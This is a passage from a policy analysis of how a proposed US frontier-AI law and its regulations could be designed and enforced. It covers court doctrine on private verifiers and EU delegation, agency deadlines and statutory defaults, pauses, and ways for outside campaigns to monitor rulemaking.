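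Judges may therefore be more likely to read the ban narrowly than to strike it down. In criminal cases they resolve serious doubts about a law's meaning in the defendant's favour, and they generally give a phrase the same meaning in civil cases under the same law. The bill's harshest penalty, prison, could therefore narrow the ban in civil cases too. If a court adopted a narrow reading to spare an engineer from prison, that could prevent the department from using a wider one to order a company to stop.

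Congress could avoid this by backing the broad prohibition with civil fines and reserving prison for people who knowingly break a published regulation or a written order. The Supreme Court has allowed criminal penalties for breaking regulations since 1911, when it upheld the prosecution of people who grazed sheep in a federal forest without the required permit. Congress has to set the penalty itself. In a 1991 drug case, the Court left open whether Congress must also give an agency closer guidance than usual when breaking the agency's rules is a crime. The disadvantage of this approach is that nobody could go to prison under the ban until the department had written its rules.

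### Private bodies with public power

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers raise a separate constitutional problem, because private organisations may not govern. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

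The 2025 telecommunications case followed the second model. A private company estimates how much the subsidies will cost, but the commission appoints its board, reviews its figures and makes the final decision. The challengers objected that the commission rubber-stamped the estimates. The Supreme Court found it sufficient that the estimates could not take effect without the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

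By that standard, most of the verifier scheme looks legally safe, because officials would approve each verifier's plan and only the Secretary could stop a release. Corrective action is the weak point, because a verifier would be making binding decisions if the regulations required developers to follow its instructions without official review. The Under Secretary could fix this by letting developers appeal and deciding each case afresh, as the telecommunications commission does, though a small office might then spend most of its time on appeals.

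Lower courts have disagreed about a close parallel in horse racing. A 2020 law lets a private authority draft safety rules for the sport, subject to the Federal Trade Commission's approval, and enforce them. One federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that private enforcement went too far, while two others upheld the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of the telecommunications ruling.

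The constitutional test does not ensure that approval involves real scrutiny. An Under Secretary who approved every plan without reading it would satisfy the test, which would also allow either a strict ceiling or one that favors developers.

### Limits on delegation in Europe

EU law limits delegation more formally. A statute that gives the Commission power to adopt delegated acts must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and the essential choices must stay in the statute. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Europe has no equivalent of the American grant to make "such rules as may be necessary".

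*Meroni* (1958) set another limit. An Italian steel company challenged a levy that two private-law bodies in Brussels had calculated, and the Court of Justice ruled that European authorities could give such bodies clearly defined executive powers, under supervision, but not wide discretion over policy. In 2014 the Court allowed an EU agency to ban certain financial trades in an emergency because the law set precise conditions. *Meroni* would restrict a separate EU agency for AI or American-style private verifiers, but it doesn't restrict the AI Office in the same way because the Office is part of the Commission.

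Harmonised standards are hard to reconcile with this rule. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when crushed rock under a Dublin building swelled and damaged it. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard for such rock was part of EU law once the Commission had cited it, so the Court could interpret it. The Court could also interpret a cited standard on AI risk management.

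But if a standard is part of EU law, and a private committee chose how much risk the standard allows, critics can argue that the committee has the kind of discretion *Meroni* forbids. The Commission would answer that it requests, reviews and cites each standard. That answer is weakest for a choice like the one between 90% and 95% in the hiring example, which the Commission's reviewers have little basis for questioning. The Court hasn't been eager to intervene. In 2022 it upheld a tobacco law that relies on privately written methods for measuring cigarette emissions, although a Dutch youth foundation complained that the industry had influenced those methods.

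In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished standards. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for four standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The Court overturned the refusal because such standards form part of EU law. A job applicant rejected by software could use the same argument to get the standard the software's maker followed, once the Commission has cited it.

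## Safeguards that keep rules tied to the law's aim

Many choices that matter a great deal to a law's supporters, such as whether to set a ceiling at five points or ten, would survive in court either way. Legislators who care about these choices need another way to control the agency. McCubbins and colleagues argued in 1987 and 1989 that legislators can do this by designing the agency's procedures well, without having to watch the agency or even know what it is doing.

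### Why correcting the agency afterwards fails

The 1989 article explains why waiting to correct an agency's mistaken rule with a new law often fails, even when everyone can see what the agency did.

Suppose that, for the invented AI law, the House wants a ceiling of 2 points on how much a model can raise novices' scores, the Senate wants 6 and the president wants 12, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own number. Without a law, models raise the scores by 40 points, so all three gain by agreeing on 5. The agency then sets the ceiling at 10. The House and Senate would like to go back to 5, but the president prefers 10 and vetoes the bill. The agency can choose any number from 2 to 12, because at least one of the three will block a bill to change it.

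If the agency sets the ceiling at 16, the House, Senate and president all want a stricter one, but they can't restore the original deal of 5. The president's ideal is 12, which is closer to 16 than to 5, so the president will sign nothing below 8. The strictest ceiling the House and Senate can now get is three points looser than the original deal, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Like the article, this example leaves out veto overrides. It also covers only one round, and an agency that needs money from the same legislators every year has more reason to be careful.

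McCubbins and colleagues conclude that the coalition that passed the law should constrain the agency before it acts. The coalition can do this through structure, by deciding which officials can stop a decision, and through process, such as rules on who may sue and who has to prove what. It can also help the people a law protects to notice problems and complain easily, which the article calls a "fire alarm".

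The burden of proof can matter as much as the ceiling. With 12 novices in each group, the test in the invented law has a standard error of about six points. If a developer must show with 95% confidence that its model's true effect is below ten points, the measured effect has to be about zero or lower, whereas an official who must show that the true effect is above ten needs a measured effect of about 20 or higher. A model with a measured effect of eight points therefore stays off the market if the developer bears the burden, but can be sold if the official does. With 300 novices in each group, the cut-offs are about 8 and 12 points, so a developer that bears the burden has a good reason to pay for the larger test.

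### Objections to the theory

Terry Moe objected in 1989 that a law's opponents also help design the agency. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on his essay, quotes him as writing that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Opponents who can't defeat a bill may settle for procedures that make the law slow to carry out and easy to challenge. An AI office with three sets of rules to write and no budget would fit this account, but haste could also explain it.

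Woods surveyed US state administrators and found evidence against part of the theory. Administrators reported that elected officials had less influence over a rule's content where agencies had to analyse its costs, risks or economic impact, especially if the rule had to pass a cost-benefit test. The survey measured perceptions, and analysis is only one kind of procedure, but the result suggests that a procedure can shift power to analysts.

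It is hard to test with data whether safeguards keep rules tied to a law's aim. Berry and Gersen (2017), in *Agency Design and Political Control*, point out that very little quantitative research links an agency's design to what it does, because there is no common scale for comparing an air pollution rule with a merger decision. Most of the evidence for particular safeguards therefore comes from individual laws.

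### Deadlines, and defaults that give them force

Agencies often miss deadlines. In 1985, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the EPA had met about 14% of the deadlines Congress set for it. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Energy had missed all 34 of its deadlines for appliance efficiency standards, by as much as 15 years.

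The largest recent example of late rulemaking followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required nearly 400 financial rules, most of them with deadlines. By July 2013, 279 of those deadlines had passed and regulators had missed 172 of them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A rule on bankers' bonuses was due in 2011. By 2024, regulators had proposed versions of it in three different years without finishing it. The delays were partly excusable because a handful of agencies had to write hundreds of rules at once, but Congress had also set no consequences for missing deadlines.

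A statutory default is a rule written into the law that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. Congress used one in the hazardous waste amendments of 1984, when it had little trust in the EPA. The agency's head had resigned the year before in a scandal over toxic waste, and in 1982 the EPA had briefly lifted a ban on burying drums of liquid waste.

The 1984 law banned untreated hazardous waste from landfills in stages between November 1986 and May 1990. At the first and last stages, companies could bury a waste only if the EPA had set a standard for treating it or had found that it would not leak. If the EPA missed either of two middle deadlines, milder restrictions applied until the full ban took effect in 1990. Companies with waste to bury therefore needed the EPA to finish setting the treatment standards.

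The EPA issued a rule for each stage on or about the due date, even though it had been missing most of its deadlines. But it put off many wastes from the stages where missing the deadline had milder consequences, so the last rule had to cover hundreds at once. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of that rule because it let companies dilute some wastes without treating the toxic chemicals in them. The law also let the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if the country had too few treatment plants, and the agency did so repeatedly.

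The default in the 1990 Clean Air Act was gentler. If the EPA was 18 months late with a toxic air standard for an industry, each plant had to apply for a permit, and the permitting authority, usually a state agency, had to set the limit it thought the EPA would have chosen. This prospect was dreaded both by state officials, who would have to do the work, and by companies, which faced uncertain limits. The EPA missed its November 2000 deadline for dozens of industries. Shortly before the default took effect in May 2002, the agency changed its regulations to let plants file a brief form first and a full application two years later. The Sierra Club sued and won a faster timetable in a settlement, and the EPA finished the overdue standards in early 2004. The default did hurry the EPA, but only after the lawsuit stopped the agency from postponing it.

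A default also needs a trigger that officials can't dispute. In 2007 Congress banned the sale of most inefficient light bulbs from 2020 unless the Department of Energy had finished a rule saving at least as much energy. In 2019 the department said the conditions for this default hadn't been met. A new administration decided in 2022 that they had, and full enforcement began only in August 2023.

In an AI law, a default threshold of 10^25 training operations would work without any help from the agency, but someone would have to define "unsafe" before a default ban on "unsafe" models could work.

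### Floors, legislative approval and expiry dates

A floor lets an agency tighten a rule but not loosen it. Congress put one in its appliance efficiency law. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the minimum efficiency of new central air conditioners by 30%. The Bush administration tried to replace this with a 20% increase, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the Energy Department could not weaken the standard. The floor did not address the department's missed deadlines, however. Officials may also hesitate to tighten a number they can never loosen, which is a real drawback when the evidence is as unsettled as it is for AI.

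Legislators can keep a say over changes in several ways. The weakest is to ask for advice. The U.S. Congress's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to its definition of a frontier model at least every two years. The strongest is to delay a new definition until Congress votes on it, as S. 2938 does.

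The Foundation for American Innovation describes a system in Maine that sends only some agency rules to the legislature for review. When the legislature gives an agency power to make rules, it must classify those rules as "routine technical" or "major substantive". The agency must submit major substantive rules to the legislature before they take effect, and they go ahead unless the legislature rejects them. For an AI law, the legislature could classify the ten-point ceiling as major substantive and the choice of test questions as routine technical.

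Congress once let a single chamber or a committee block an agency's action, but the Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Blocking a rule now takes a new law. Some committees still have informal influence. The Pentagon asks them for approval before it moves money between programmes, and the Foundation for American Innovation reports that such requests rose after the ruling from about 40 a year to nearly 70. The Pentagon complies because the same committees write its laws and budget every year. An AI office whose funding Congress renewed annually would have a similar reason to comply, but this would also give a committee chair close to the industry influence over the office.

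A sunset clause makes a power or a rule expire unless the legislature renews it. This forces a review, which would suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, but it also favours whoever can block a bill. For example, the US federal programme that protected high-risk chemical plants against terrorists expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote, and inspectors lost their authority over some 3,200 sites. Supporters of an AI restriction should therefore be wary of giving it an expiry date. If the power to loosen the restriction expired instead, its opponents would need a new law to renew that power.

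### Outsiders who can sue, watch and take part

Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has let any person sue the EPA for failing to do something the law requires, and courts can award legal costs. These citizen suits helped produce the court orders that led to most of the toxic air rules Wagner and colleagues studied. Their role was smaller in a broader count by the GAO, which found that nine of the 32 major rules the EPA issued between mid-2008 and mid-2013 followed settlements of lawsuits over deadlines. The GAO also found that the settlements set dates without dictating the rules' content, though critics complain that an agency friendly to the plaintiffs can use such settlements to rush a rule through.

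A later Congress can narrow the right to sue. President Trump signed a permitting law on 3 December 2026 meant to limit "frivolous litigation" over energy projects, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026). The same committee is handling the FRONTIER Act.

Public logs of private meetings are inexpensive to keep and useful to researchers. Krawiec could calculate the financial industry's share of contacts on the Volcker rule only because regulators had published their logs. But those logs didn't make the meetings more balanced. Disclosure can also push conversations elsewhere, such as to a governor's office, so a rule on logs should cover the White House and anyone else who passes requests to the agency.

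Paying public interest groups to take part addresses the imbalance more directly. A 1975 law let the Federal Trade Commission spend up to $1 million a year to support people who had something to add to a rulemaking but couldn't afford to take part. Businesses complained that the commission was funding its own supporters, and Congress restricted the programme in 1980 and repealed it in 1994. California has had a similar programme for insurance since 1988. Insurers there pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a decision. Most of the money has gone to Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the ballot measure that created the programme. This is awkward, though it may also reflect how few groups have the necessary expertise.

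The largest AI developers could easily afford a levy of $2 million a year, which could pay ten specialists. A body outside the AI agency should choose who gets the money, to avoid the commission's problem.

### The FRONTIER Act's 180 days

The bill before the US House of Representatives provides no default if the Under Secretary misses the 180-day deadlines for its three main sets of regulations. Even an established agency would struggle to meet those deadlines. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the Secretary must first find, vet and appoint a head of the office, who must then hire staff. The government's existing AI testing centre might have been quicker, but it had recently lost senior people.

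A missed deadline would affect each part of the bill differently.

| Provision | What happens if the office is late |
|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks and annual audits | They start after a year, but without the detailed minimum requirements |
| Registration of large developers | It starts after a year, on a form the office may not have written |
| Reports of serious incidents | Developers have no official channel to send them through |
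| Private verifiers | The duty to hire one doesn't begin |
| Enforcement by state attorneys general | It may have to wait for regulations on how states sign up, which have no deadline |
| Ban on new state obligations for developers | It applies from the first day |

The registration clause comes closest to a statutory default. After the first year, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. Read literally, this would stop every large developer from building or running frontier models if the office never opened a register. But the penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about 1% of the minimum a large developer spends on AI. A judge would also be reluctant to fine a company for not filing a statement if the office had given it no way to file one.

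The bill has no citizen-suit provision. Under general administrative law, the best-placed plaintiff in a suit over delay might be a company that wants to become a verifier, since it loses business every month that it can't get a licence. But it may be reluctant to sue the office that decides on its application.

In a statement that Capitol Releases published, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though with flaws to fix. The deadlines would be fairly easy to fix. Congress could give the office 18 months and delay the ban on state obligations until the federal rules are in force. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes that ban as matching what the Act itself governs, and without regulations the Act would govern much less. Developers badly want one national rule, so the delay would give them a reason to press for the regulations,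 though they might face several different state laws in the meantime.

If no verifier had a licence after two years, the law could require the largest developers to hire any qualified assessor that met its independence rules. That would be worse than licensed verification, but it would keep the bill's heaviest duty in force even if the licensing office had no staff.

### A pause that lasts until the rules exist

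The Sanders and Casar bill takes the idea of a default much further by halting advanced AI from the start and lifting the halt once the rules are ready.

Suppose a testing rule would cost the industry $500 million a year. Without a pause, each month of delay saves it about $42 million. If a pause costs the industry $2 billion a month, delay costs it far more than it saves, and developers will want the agency to have the staff and data to decide quickly.

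Developers might even fight less over the rule's content. Suppose a lax version would cost them only $100 million a year. Over ten years, it would save them $4 billion compared with the strict version, but they lose that much in two months of the pause. They would be better off with the strict rule if it came more than two months sooner than the lax one.

Weak rules are usually quicker to write than strict ones, so an official under pressure from developers, investors and customers could copy the companies' own frameworks into a regulation in a few weeks and call it finished. A strict rule takes longer because it needs evidence about what each test measures. The 1984 waste law created similar pressure, and its last and most hurried rule was partly too lax.

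A pause also reverses the usual incentives to sue. A developer normally gains when a court strikes down a rule. But if that would bring back the pause, the developer has good reason to defend the rule, while a group that opposes advanced AI altogether could sue just to restore the pause. The statute should specify whether the pause returns if a court strikes down the rule, so that judges don't have to guess.

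Congress could reduce the pressure for weak rules by listing what the regulations must contain before the pause can end. For the invented law, the list might include a numerical ceiling, a test with a standard error of at most two points, and a laboratory ready to run the test. Congress could also set a date when a strict statutory default replaces the pause, so that neither a slow department nor a hostile Congress could extend the pause indefinitely. People who want a permanent halt would dislike that date, but it might win votes from people who fear one.

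Voluntary pauses lack these features. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development and paused training of its most capable models, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. A company can end such a pause whenever it likes. Florida has sought a binding pause that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeds, somebody will have to decide when the guardrails are good enough.

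### What a campaign can do after the law passes

Campaigns often respond to a proposed rule by asking supporters to send comments. Steven Balla and co-authors studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on EPA rules from 2012 to 2016 and found that the agency was less responsive to the campaigns than to more detailed, individually written comments.

The two largest campaigns in US rulemaking concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission received about 3.7 million comments, most of them in favour of strong protection. It adopted strong rules the next year, though President Obama had also publicly asked for them. In 2017, under a new president, the commission received about 22 million comments and repealed the rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of those comments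 were fake.

A campaign with 100,000 supporters and one statistician should probably have the statistician write to the agency about the size of the test and the supporters write to Congress. Yackee found that interest groups had less influence over rules when Congress was paying attention, and constituents' letters are a good way to get that attention.

Anyone can also petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. The agency has to answer, but the answer can take years. Campaigners asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars in 1999, the agency refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court overturned the refusal in 2007. The first standards came in 2010. The FDA took only a little over two years to act on the petition against Red No. 3, but the law left it almost no choice.

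Lawsuits over deadlines have a better record, although winning one may not settle much, because the plaintiff can't control who will be in government when the rule arrives. Dodd-Frank gave the Securities and Exchange Commission until April 2011 to issue a rule making oil and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments. The commission issued one in 2012, after the charity Oxfam sued over the delay, but the industry got a court to strike it down in 2013. Oxfam sued again and got a court to enforce the deadline, and a second rule followed in 2016. Congress overturned that rule in February 2017, and the commission issued a third, weaker one in December 2020.

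The estimate below is for a campaign that follows one contested AI rule all the way through.

| Stage | Time | Staff | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 18 months | One technical specialist, and a lawyer for a quarter of the time | 1.9 |
| Preparing and filing comments | 6 months | Two specialists and a lawyer | 1.5 |
| Redrafting and White House review | 18 months | A specialist half the time and a lawyer a quarter | 1.1 |
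| Lawsuit | 18 months | A lawyer, and a specialist for a quarter of the time | 1.9 |

This comes to about 6.4 person-years of work over five years, or about $1.3 million at $200,000 per person-year. Running the large test independently would add perhaps $300,000, if each of its 600 novices cost $500. A well-funded charity can afford this for one rule, but the FRONTIER Act would have three under way at once. A team of three for each would mean hiring nine people almost as soon as the bill passed. Campaigns tend to spend their money on getting a law passed, and it would be better to save some of it for the years afterwards.

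### Signs that a rule is leaving the law's aim

Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of capture or drift. The documents in the fifth, sixth and seventh rows will exist only if the FRONTIER Act becomes law.

| Sign | Where an outsider can find it |
|---|---|
| The planned date slips twice, or the rule moves to "long-term actions" | The government's twice-yearly list of planned regulations |
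| Nearly all meetings before the proposal are with developers | The White House log of meetings, and officials' calendars, through a freedom of information request |
| A key term narrows during White House review | The record of changes that agencies must make available after the review |
| The number of companies covered falls sharply | The cost estimates published with the proposed and final rules |
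| A decision on the compute threshold ignores better algorithms | The Under Secretary's published review, at least every two years |
| A developer loosens its safety framework shortly before a release | The justification it must post within 30 days |
| There are few verifiers, or they depend on one or two clients | The GAO's yearly report on verifiers |
| Inspectors find almost no violations | Enforcement figures, checked against an outside audit like the one in New York |

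The verifiers' reports would be the most useful documents, but the bill exempts the government's copies from the Freedom of Information Act. An outsider who thought a developer had cut too much from the public version could ask a state attorney general to challenge the redactions, if the state had been able to sign up.
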